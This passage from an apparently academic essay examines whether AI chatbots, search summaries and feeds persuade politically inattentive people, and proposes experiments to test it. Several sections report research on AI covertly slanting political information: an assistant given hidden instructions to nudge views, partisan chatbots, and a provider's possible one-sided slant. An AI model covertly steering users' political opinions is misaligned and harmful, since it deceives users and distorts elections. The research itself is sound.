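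Television is less selective than a personalized feed. The Wesleyan count includes broadcast television advertisements as well as streaming and online ones, and a broadcast advertisement during a football game reaches everyone watching, whether or not they follow politics. That audience is closer to Prior's captive audience of the 1970s than a feed's audience is.

How much political advertising inattentive people see may depend largely on where they live. Seven states accounted for nearly half of all political advertising in the 2026 cycle, according to Greenwood, and the Texas Senate race alone cost $600 million. An inattentive Texan could hardly have avoided the advertisements, while an equally inattentive person in a state without a close race might have seen very few.

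### How reach varies with awareness

People who are more interested in politics see more political content in their feeds. The most interested Dutch users had 3.6 times as much news in their Facebook feeds as the least interested, and the TikTok test accounts that saw the most campaign posts saw 1.9 times as many as those that saw the fewest. If every item had the same chance of being new to its reader, inattentive people would need to respond 1.9 to 3.6 times as strongly to each one to change as much as attentive people. The earlier calculation from DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning suggested that inattentive people accept unwelcome messages only about a third more often than attentive people do.

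Repetition can narrow that difference. Suppose that each day a message in a feed gets through to 2% of the least interested people and, using the Dutch ratio, 7.2% of the most interested. Suppose also that the days are independent and that, as in the earlier example, the least interested accept the message at a rate of .80 and the most interested at a rate of .60.

| | Least interested | Most interested |
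|---|---|---|
| After 10 days: received it at least once | .18 | .53 |
| After 10 days: changed | .15 | .32 |
| After 100 days: received it at least once | .87 | 1.00 |
| After 100 days: changed | .69 | .60 |

After ten days, attentive people have changed their minds about twice as often as inattentive people. After a hundred days, nearly all attentive people have seen the message and further copies have no effect on them, while inattentive people are still catching up and have begun to change their minds more often. A feed could resemble the very intense message in Zaller's model, but only if the same argument kept appearing for months and the software did not start filtering it out. The second condition is doubtful, because each time a person swipes past the message in the first ten days, the software gets another signal to stop showing it.

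An advertiser can keep paying for the message to appear. If a campaign buys an audience without regard to interest in politics, the least and most interested people receive the advertisement at about the same rate from the first day, so which group changes more depends only on how readily each accepts the message. With the acceptance rates from the invented example, an advertisement that reached half of each group would change 40% of the least interested and 30% of the most interested. Those percentages are far too high for a real advertisement, so the actual difference would be tiny.

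## Whether the opinion changes last and affect votes

An advertisement or chatbot that changes someone's mind in September affects a November election only if some of the change lasts until then and the person votes. In Zaller's model, a new consideration influences someone more if they hold few others, but later considerations can also displace it more easily.

### One new reason among two or twenty

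Suppose two people oppose a tariff. An inattentive person has two reasons against it, and an attentive person has twenty. Each accepts one reason in favor, and then ten more reasons against the tariff start to circulate. If people answer a survey from one reason drawn at random, their chances of supporting the tariff are:

| | Two reasons at first | Twenty reasons at first |
|---|---|---|
| After accepting one reason in favor | 33% | 5% |
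| After also accepting all ten later reasons against | 8% | 3% |
| After accepting only the later reasons they are likely to receive | 25% | 3% |

If both people hear all ten later reasons, the inattentive person loses about three-quarters of the change and the attentive person about a third. But inattentive people seldom hear later reasons. The last row uses the reception rates from the earlier example, so the inattentive person hears one of the ten reasons and the attentive person hears nine. The inattentive person then keeps most of the change. A feed that regularly showed them politics would make their new opinion easier to displace, unless it kept showing them arguments for the same side.

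People can also forget an argument without hearing anything against it. Someone who rarely thinks about tariffs has few occasions to recall a new argument about them, so inattentive people may forget sooner. But as Enns pointed out, an impression can outlast the argument that produced it. We can't tell from the model alone which of these effects is larger.

### How quickly persuasion fades

Several experiments with chatbots surveyed people again weeks or months later. Chen and colleagues reached 3,412 of the 5,198 participants in their first study five weeks afterward. The chatbot and the video of a teacher had each kept a little over half of their effect, averaged over three questions about immigrants, so the loss doesn't seem specific to AI.

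Lin and colleagues estimated that about a third of the change in people's preference between Harris and Trump remained more than a month later. The estimate drops to a quarter assuming that everyone who skipped the follow-up returned to their original opinion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. British participants discussed policy with either an AI or a human persuader, and the researchers surveyed 2,782 of them again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversation.

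| Study | Time since persuasion | Effect at first | Effect later | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, social media pilot | 3 weeks | 0.168 standard deviations | 0.101 | 60% |
| Chen and colleagues | 5 weeks | 0.363 scale points | 0.206 | 57% |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | 1 month | – | – | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues | Over a month | – | – | About a third |
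| Hackenburg and colleagues | 10 months | 12.9 points out of 100 | 1.9 | 14% |

In the pilot by Velez and colleagues, the effect was between 0.06 and 0.08 standard deviations from the fifth to the eighth week after the first survey. About nine weeks after the researchers removed the hidden instructions, it was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. Eight weeks after the first survey, people who had used the slanted assistant were still less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, a change that lasted better than the others. A claim about what experts think may be easier to retain than an argument.

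It is unknown how long the effect of covert asides about basic income lasts. The researchers planned a follow-up survey four weeks after the experiment but canceled it because the initial effect was so small.

These figures are averages across all participants, and there is little evidence on whether changes last longer among attentive or inattentive people. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points compared with 5.4), but they measured this immediately after the conversation. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) includes an experiment in which 1,104 Democrats chatted with a bot for five minutes, either about how Republicans think about environmental policy or about cats and dogs. Most of the added warmth toward Republicans faded within a week, and what remained was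 strongest among the most extreme partisans. This is an indirect hint that changes last longer among attentive people, since extreme partisans probably follow politics more than most. But some extreme partisans may know very little about politics, and liking the other party is different from accepting its arguments.

A default AI channel could make up for fading by repeating its message. Suppose each exposure adds the same amount and 40% of the accumulated effect survives each month. The total would level off at about 1.7 times the effect of one exposure if people saw the message monthly, and about five times if they saw it weekly. Later exposures probably add less than the first, since the weekly surveys by Velez and colleagues showed no clear growth in the effect. Fading also seems to slow over time. If people kept losing 60% of the remaining effect every month, almost none would be left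 after ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues still found a small part of it.

How long opinion changes last hardly matters when people see the content just before voting. A chatbot that favored one side the night before an election would need to change opinions for only a day to affect votes.

### When messages cancel out

Even lasting changes may not affect an election result if they go in opposite directions. In the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, talking to the pro-Harris chatbot raised the share of people who said they would vote for Harris by 2.1 percentage points, while talking to the pro-Trump chatbot raised the share for Trump by 1.4. If equal numbers of voters talked to each, most of the effect would cancel out. Rival campaigns with similar budgets and tools would also largely offset each other, provided they reached the same kinds of voters.

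Opposing campaigns can cancel each other out, but nothing automatically offsets one AI provider's slant. Suppose two campaigns each win over 3% of all voters from the other side. Thousands of people change their minds, but the result stays the same. If an AI company's slant shifts just 1% of voters from one side to the other, the margin changes by two points, because one side gains a point and the other loses one.

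Hackenburg and colleagues point out that equal access to the best AI would not remove this risk. A company could still favor one side by deciding which positions its models will argue for, even if both campaigns paid for the same product.

Still, competition between AI companies could restore some balance, because people use different products, which may lean in different directions. Users may also resist a provider they think opposes their politics, but judging by the warnings DiGiuseppe and Robison tested, suspicion would probably offset only a small part of a shared slant.

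A balanced summary avoids the problem differently. Under the two-message model, it should leave inattentive people's opinions about the same overall, though they might still learn something.

### What people learn from AI answers

AI can help people answer political questions while they can consult it. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave 1,463 Californians either the state's official voter guide or a chatbot that drew only on that guide. They then quizzed each person on one of three propositions in the November 2024 election. Chatbot users got about 89% of the harder questions right, compared with 76% for guide readers, and were about half as likely to feel highly certain of a wrong answer. The two groups did equally well on easy questions.

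A week later, participants took another quiz without the guide or the chatbot. Both groups got about two-thirds of the answers right, so the chatbot's advantage had disappeared. This suggests that the chatbot was better for looking things up than for remembering them. It doesn't show that participants had forgotten everything, because both groups had used the same information. People who chose to go back to the chatbot during the week scored 9 points higher than chatbot users who didn't, but they may have been more interested to begin with.

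Ash and colleagues found a small sign that AI makes political information less of a chore for people who know little. They asked participants how much they would need to be paid to answer one more question. Among people with little prior knowledge of their proposition, those with the chatbot asked for about 6 cents less than the 47 cents requested by those with the guide. This difference appeared only when the researchers had told participants how well they did on the first quiz.

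The chatbot had no clear effect on how people voted, but the experiment was too small to rule one out. On two of the three propositions, chatbot users were about 9 percentage points more likely than guide readers to report voting yes, but the margins of error were 12 to 13 points. The result is therefore only weak evidence that balanced information leaves average opinion unchanged.

Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes another experiment, with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Those who used a nonpartisan AI voter guide chose candidates who matched their policy preferences more closely than those who used their usual sources did. Such guides could change many individual votes without favoring either party. But Stanford Impact Labs notes that people with little political knowledge are the least likely to use voter guides, so the people who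 could learn the most from them may miss the benefit.

The people who report learning the most may not be the least interested, either. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) tested a chatbot that helps people compare parties. Users with the second-highest level of political interest had about twice the odds of reporting a larger gain in knowledge as users with the highest level. This resembles Zaller's prediction that people in the middle change most, although it concerns learning rather than persuasion.

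People are poor judges of what they have learned from AI. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. An inattentive person could pick up several false claims from a chatbot and still feel better informed.

### How much inattentive people count at the polls

Surveys of all adults include people who never vote, so a change in inattentive people's opinions affects surveys more than elections. The Outsiders in the Pew report are 31% of US adults, but they were only about 20% of voters in 2024, assuming 75% of other adults voted. A five-point change among Outsiders alone would move a survey of all adults by about 1.6 points but the vote by only about 1 point.

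The difference is probably larger in midterm elections. In the voter records that Velez and colleagues used for California, Florida and South Dakota, 72% of active registered voters voted in 2024, compared with 48% in the 2022 midterms. Many of those who skip midterms presumably pay little attention to politics.

A small change could still decide a close race. In 2024, Californians rejected Proposition 32, which would have raised the minimum wage, by 6.08 million votes to 5.76 million, according to results Ash and colleagues list. It would have passed if just over 1.3% of everyone who voted on it had switched from no to yes. An effect as large as the covert assistant's uncertain 1-point effect on a basic-income ballot would have fallen just short.

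If only Outsiders had changed their minds, and they made up 20% of California's voters too, nearly 7% of the Outsiders who voted would have had to switch sides. That is about seven times the covert assistant's estimated effect. Inattentive people could decide an election like this one only if they were much easier to persuade than the participants in that experiment, or if attentive people moved in the same direction.

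### From changing minds to taking action

AI can also get people to act, but the approaches that change opinions most don't necessarily prompt the most action. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Participants chatted for about seven minutes with an AI that either urged them to sign a real petition or discussed a neutral subject. They could then sign with their name and email address. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

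The researchers compared 15 combinations of AI model and instructions in the first experiment and eight persuasion strategies in the second. The combinations and strategies that most increased support for a petition did not clearly produce more signatures in either experiment (the correlations were 0.05 and 0.18). Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it raised signing by only 16.2 points, the least of the eight strategies. A strategy that could combine all the others, including asking for small commitments and planning when to act, raised it by 23.7 points.

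Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the increase in signing came mostly from people who did. Inattentive people with no firm view on an issue may therefore adopt a new opinion without acting on it. Those who already lean one way might be easier to prompt into action.

The near-zero correlations are less decisive than they look. Eight strategies are very few for estimating a correlation, and all of them had fairly similar effects on signing. The correlations also compare versions of the AI, not individuals, so they don't show whether a person who changes their mind is more likely to act. Signing an online petition right after the conversation takes a minute, whereas voting may require a trip to a polling place weeks later.

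Choosing a candidate may follow opinion more closely than signing a petition does. In the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, the pro-Harris and pro-Trump chatbots left people 2.9 points apart in candidate preference on a 100-point scale, and 3.1 percentage points apart in the share who said they would vote for Harris. The experiment measured stated votes, not actual ones, but the similarity makes sense because someone who already plans to vote can act on a new preference without extra effort. Inattentive people are less likely to be planning to vote, so many of them would also need a reason to turn out.

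## How to test who is persuaded when exposure is not chosen

Velez and colleagues followed persuasion in everyday use but recruited few people who ignore politics. Agarwal and Sen varied a real default AI channel but did not ask about political opinions. A study that combined their methods could measure how often such a channel reaches people at each level of political awareness, and how much it changes the opinions of those it reaches.

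### Changing the search page at random

Search summaries are the easiest default channel to test, because a browser extension can change them without Google's help. The study could run as follows:

1. Test people's political knowledge and record their opinions on issues that come up in everyday searches, such as rent control or fluoride in tap water.
2. Have everyone install an extension that randomly gives them ordinary summaries, no summaries, or summaries that the researchers have rewritten to favor one side, using only true statements.
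3. For several months, log each search, the text of any summary and how long it stays on the screen.
4. Ask for people's opinions again, then quiz them on what the summaries said.
5. Show the rewritten text directly to a random half of those who had no summaries, and ask for their opinions once more.
6. Repeat the opinion questions a month later.

Comparing ordinary pages with pages that have no summaries would show how Google's real summaries affect opinions. Those summaries may lean one way on rent control and the other way on fluoride, so the researchers should rate each summary's slant before they look at anyone's opinions. The rewritten summaries would show how much a company could change people's opinions if it decided to favor a side.

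Agarwal and Sen's extension already logs whether a summary appeared, where it was on the page, and every scroll and click. The 770 people in their two main groups made 70,132 searches in two weeks, about 91 each. If 0.18% of searches mention a party or politician, as in the German browsing records, a thousand people would make only about 160 such searches in two weeks, and about 70 of those would produce a summary. The study therefore has to last for months and focus on issues that people look up for practical reasons.

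A company that controls the page can run a much larger test. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyzes an experiment in which The Washington Post showed randomly chosen readers an AI answer above the search results on its site. The experiment covered 37,561 readers and ran from October 1 to November 7, 2024, a period that included the presidential election. But people who search a newspaper's site probably follow politics more than most. The newspaper also assigned readers by browser cookie, so someone who used both a phone and a laptop could have ended up in both groups. Google could run the same kind of test on a much broader audience if it let researchers survey some of its users.

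### Separating reception from acceptance

A record of what appeared on the screen overstates how much people absorb, because they skip things, and a record of clicks misses anyone who reads a summary without clicking on its links. In *SearchLog*, He, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe an extension that also records scrolling, the words under the cursor and the text of AI summaries, though even these records can't prove that someone took in the words. The researchers designed the extension for supervised laboratory sessions, partly because such logs can contain very private material.

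A quiz can test this if the researchers allow for guessing. Suppose that 40% of people whose summaries mentioned a fact about fluoride pick it from four options, and that 25% of people who never saw it do too. If r is the share who took in the fact and everyone else guesses equally well, then:

.40 = r + .25 × (1 − r), so r = .20

The researchers would need to work out r separately for each awareness group, because attentive people are more likely to have known the fact already.

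Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on the people reached by dividing the average effect by the rate of exposure. This works poorly when a message reaches few people, because the division also magnifies error. Suppose a group's average effect has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 0.025 standard deviations. If the summaries reached 10% of the group, the standard error of the effect on those people would be 0.25 standard deviations, about as large as the effect of a one-sided summary in the experiment on health topics.

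The study should therefore also show some people the text directly. Direct exposure gives a much more precise estimate of acceptance, but it includes people who would normally have scrolled past the text and who may respond differently.

### Why a straight line would miss a hump

Researchers often test whether a trait matters with a straight-line interaction, which assumes that each step up in awareness changes the effect by the same amount. In the first example of Zaller's model, people with low, middle and high awareness had chances of .08, .20 and .09 of changing their minds. The best straight line through these figures rises by only .005 per step, so a researcher who relied on it would report that awareness made no difference, although the middle group changed more than twice as often as the others.

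Splitting people into two groups can be worse, because the same data can support opposite conclusions depending on where the middle group goes. If researchers combine it with the low group, the less aware change at an average rate of .14 and the more aware at .09. If they combine it with the high group, the less aware change at .08 and the more aware at .145.

*When Audiences Can Tune Out* (Srinivasan, 2025) shows that this can happen in experiments that let people choose what to watch. When the alternative to a political message is more attractive, more people choose it, which moves the dividing line between the two groups. Srinivasan solves this by using at least three groups or fitting a curve that can bend. Either solution would also work for awareness.

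It also helps to estimate reception and acceptance separately. In Zaller's model, reception only rises with awareness and acceptance of an unwelcome message only falls, so researchers can fit a simple curve to each, then multiply the two to see whether persuasion peaks at intermediate awareness.

### Choosing a measure of awareness

Clifford and Jerit (2016) cite the political scientist Jeffery Mondak's view that factual questions are the best available measure. But people taking a survey online can look up the answers. Munzert, Ramirez-Ruiz and colleagues (2022), in *Who's cheating on your survey?*, compared survey answers with web-tracking records and found that 23% of a German panel had looked up at least one answer. Smith, Clifford and Jerit (2020) report that other researchers have detected rates as high as 41%.

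People were more likely to look up answers if they knew less about politics but felt competent to understand it. Lookups therefore put some inattentive people in the attentive group, which makes the groups look more alike. Munzert and colleagues found that lookups hardly changed how knowledge was related to things like political interest or voting. But they did not test persuasion, and their data come from 2017 to 2019, before chatbots were common.

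AI makes it easier to look things up. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin gave 250 people a survey about drones and privacy (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). Signs such as pasted text suggested that fewer than 10% of participants from Prolific used AI to write an answer, compared with more than 80% from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The survey's questions were open-ended and about privacy, so the rates for a political quiz may be quite different.

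Suppose a message moves the less aware half of a sample by 0.05 standard deviations and the more aware half by 0.02. If 20% of the less aware half look up the answers and are classified as aware, the measured gap between the groups falls from 0.030 to 0.025. If 80% do, it falls to 0.017, and few people remain in the group classified as less aware.

*Measuring Political Knowledge and Not Search Proficiency in Online Surveys* reports that well-worded instructions cut lookups by about two-thirds. Also asking respondents to promise not to look anything up, and asking anyone who looked up an answer to stop, reduced the share doing so to 3%. Nobody looked up the answers when asked to identify officeholders from photographs. A browser extension can also record lookups made in that browser, but not those made on a phone.

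The quiz has to come before the experiment changes the search page. Someone who searches for a quiz question may get the answer from an AI summary, so people with summaries could score higher than people without them.

Respondents who click at random will fail the quiz and look politically inattentive, and their random opinions will make it harder to detect persuasion in that group. Pew Research Center (2026) compared trap questions with two other ways of removing bogus respondents from surveys that anyone can join. Xu and Malkin warn that AI can answer typical trap questions correctly.

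Other measures avoid the lookup problem but can mislead in different ways:

- **Stated interest.** People can't look up how interested they are, but they can exaggerate it. Someone can also be very interested in politics and poorly informed about it.
- **Issue familiarity.** This is only a rough substitute for political awareness, but the study should still record it, because knowledge of the issue may be what actually protects people. Researchers could then compare politically attentive people who know the issue with those who have never heard of it.
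- **Entertainment preference.** As in the partisan-news experiments, the answer depends on which other options people have.
- **Turnout.** Besides being a poor guide to attention, turnout is something people misreport: Style and Jerit (2020) checked survey answers against official records and found that some people overstated whether they had registered and voted.

Unlike the other measures, official turnout records cover people who refuse to take part in the study.

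### Who never joins the study

Velez and colleagues used those records to compare their participants with all active registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota.

| | Voted in 2022 | Voted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All active registered voters | 48.2% | 72.2% |
| Invited by email | 45.5% | 72.7% |
| Started the first survey | 54.8% | 78.3% |
| Randomly assigned to a group | 61.0% | 83.1% |
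| Answered the final survey | 62.5% | 83.9% |

The imbalance arose because people who had voted in 2022 were more likely to join and keep participating. They were nearly twice as likely as invited non-voters to end up in the experiment (about 8.5 in 10,000 compared with 4.5). The invitations did not cause the imbalance, since the people invited had voted slightly less often in 2022 than registered voters in general.

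Researchers can correct for this by giving non-voters more weight. To match the 2022 turnout of all registered voters, each non-voter in the experiment would count as about 1.3 people. But this works only if the non-voters who joined resemble those who didn't. A non-voter who signs up for months of research with an AI assistant may be more curious about public affairs than one who declines.

Weighting also can't represent people who had no chance of joining. Only about a third of registered voters in the three states had an email address on file, and the files exclude anyone who isn't registered. Recruiting from survey panels would add some unregistered people, but only those who like taking surveys or will take them for money.

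Requiring a browser extension excludes still more people. Agarwal and Sen accepted only people who used Chrome as their sole browser on a desktop computer. Participants also needed at least 10 visits to Google, visits to 25 different websites and 10 days of browsing in the previous 20 days. These rules kept out people who used their computer mainly for surveys, but also anyone who does nearly everything on a phone.

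A better study would send letters to randomly chosen addresses, supply a phone version of the software and randomly vary the payment for joining. If people who join only for $200 respond differently from people who join for $50, those who refuse both amounts may respond differently from both groups.

### How many people it would take

Even with a perfect sample, comparing two groups requires far more people than measuring one average effect. The overall estimate for the covert assistant had a standard error of 0.018. Splitting the sample into two equal groups leaves half as many people in each, which multiplies the standard error of each group's effect by √2. Subtracting one effect from the other combines their errors and multiplies it by √2 again:

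Standard error of the difference = 0.018 × √2 × √2 = 0.036

By the usual standard, researchers can distinguish a difference from zero if it is more than 1.96 times its standard error. Here that threshold is about 0.07, or about twice the average effect of 0.034. Even if the assistant had no effect on the more aware half and moved the less aware half by 0.068, the experiment would probably have missed the difference.

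Unequal groups make the difference harder to detect. If inattentive people were only a fifth of the sample, the standard error of the difference would be 2.5 times the overall standard error instead of twice, and the difference would have to exceed 0.088. The study should therefore recruit as many inattentive people as attentive ones, even if they cost more to find.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, researchers need it to be about 2.8 times its standard error. The number of people required is therefore:

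N = N₀ × (2.8 × s / D)²

N₀ is the number of people in an existing experiment, s is the standard error of a difference between two equal groups in that experiment, and D is the true difference. The table applies this to the covert assistant and the open conversation. For the open conversation, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, N₀ is 1,406 and s is 0.054.

| If inattentive people respond | People needed: covert assistant | People needed: open conversation |
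|---|---|---|
| Twice as strongly as attentive people | 51,000 | 560 |
| A third more strongly | 276,000 | 3,000 |

A few thousand people are enough to compare acceptance between groups if everyone receives a strong message directly. For reception, about 200 people in each group would usually be enough to tell a rate of 10% from one of 20%. Measuring the total effect of a weak message that people meet in passing takes the most resources. Researchers could estimate it by multiplying reception by acceptance, but only if they assume that the people who respond most to a strong message also respond most to a weak one. Testing that assumption would probably require a platform's cooperation.

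Srinivasan's experiment was too small to establish whether inattentive people are easier to persuade. It randomly assigned 823 people to see an advertisement for gun control, one against it, or one about texting while driving. The advertisement against gun control reduced support for it by 0.45 points on a seven-point scale among people who engaged with politics on three days a week or fewer, and by 0.25 points among those who did so every day. The difference of 0.20 fits the idea that inattentive people are easier to persuade, but its standard error is about 0.25, so it could easily be due to chance.

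### Measuring who would rather not see it

Awareness tests don't show who would have avoided the message if they could, which matters because a default channel is supposed to bypass that choice. The 2019 design by de Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues could be adapted to identify these people. Researchers would first ask everyone whether they wanted AI summaries of political subjects switched on or off. They would then let a random half choose their setting and randomly assign one to everyone else. Among people in the assigned group who wanted summaries off, comparing those who got them with those who didn't would show how the summaries affect people who would have avoided them.

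A yes-or-no choice doesn't show how strongly people feel. Someone who finds summaries slightly annoying gives the same answer as someone who can't stand politics. Srinivasan's method measures the strength of the preference by asking for the lowest payment a person would accept to see the message. A computer then draws a payment at random. If it is at least as much as the person asked for, they see the message and are paid the amount drawn. Otherwise, they don't take part. People do best by answering honestly, because if they ask for too much, they may miss a payment they would have accepted, and if they ask for too little, they may have to see the message for less than they wanted.

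Srinivasan used this method to put a price on watching a one-minute advertisement, with prices from 10 cents to $2. The advertisement against gun control changed opinions by similar amounts regardless of people's price. Among the people most willing to watch, the advertisement for gun control moved the issue up a third of a place in a ranking of five issues by importance. It did not move the issue among the least willing. If people who avoid political messages were the easiest to persuade, we would expect the opposite, but this difference could also be due to chance.

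Pricing uses data more efficiently than a choice design because everyone states a price and everyone who takes part is randomly assigned a message. Srinivasan calculates that, for equally precise estimates, dividing people into K equal groups by price takes K/6 as many participants as a choice design with two groups. Two groups would need a third as many people, and three groups half as many. The calculation assumes that price measures willingness perfectly.

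For AI summaries, researchers could ask people how much they would need to be paid to keep political summaries switched on for a month. Srinivasan also suggests using time instead of money. Researchers could ask how many extra seconds a person would wait for a page without a summary, and then make them wait. This may be more realistic, since avoiding a summary normally takes a moment's scrolling, and a dollar means more to some people than to others.

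The method excludes the people who most want to avoid the message. Nearly everyone in Srinivasan's experiment was offered $1, and 60 of the 883 people recruited wanted more, so they never saw an advertisement. A study of default channels needs to include these people, because in everyday life a default would show them the message anyway. Offering a much higher payment to a few participants chosen at random would keep some of these people in the study.

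The prices people state in an experiment may not predict what they do at home. Researchers could check this by using a browser extension to measure how long each person leaves political summaries on the screen, then comparing that time with the person's price. The analysis should keep price and political awareness separate, since well-informed people may also want to avoid politics.

### What would confirm or refute the claim

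The main result would be the intention-to-treat effect in each third of the awareness scale. The direct-exposure test would help explain it.

| Effect of the summaries on the least aware third | Acceptance when shown the text directly | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Larger than in both other thirds | Higher than in the others | The claim is right, for the reason Zaller's model gives |
| Larger than in both other thirds | About the same | The claim is right, but because the summaries reached them more or told them something others had already heard |
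| No larger than in the others | Higher than in the others | Inattentive people are easier to persuade, but the summaries don't reach enough of them |
| No larger than in the others | About the same | The claim is wrong, and so is premise 2 for these messages |

The comparison of acceptance should cover only people whose leanings the message contradicts.

Finding no difference would refute the claim only if the study could also rule out any difference large enough to matter. Researchers would need to set that threshold in advance and recruit enough people to test it. If they chose 0.02 standard deviations and found no difference at all, they would need about 32,000 people to keep the margin of error within that threshold, assuming the same precision as the covert-assistant experiment.

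Dobrzynska and Blais object that Zaller's model can fit almost any result. To meet that objection, researchers should also commit to a prediction before they see how the summaries changed opinions. Once they have measured reception and acceptance, they could publish a ranking of how much they expect each of the three groups to change. If reception and acceptance matched the original example, the middle group should change most. If the least aware group changed most, that would support the claim about default channels but count against the model's prediction.

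Results could differ by issue, so the study should cover several, including one that divides the parties. It would also need a separate version for social media feeds, where software picks the subject. An extension could insert or hide political posts at random, and the researchers could see whether people who swipe past these posts soon stop getting them.
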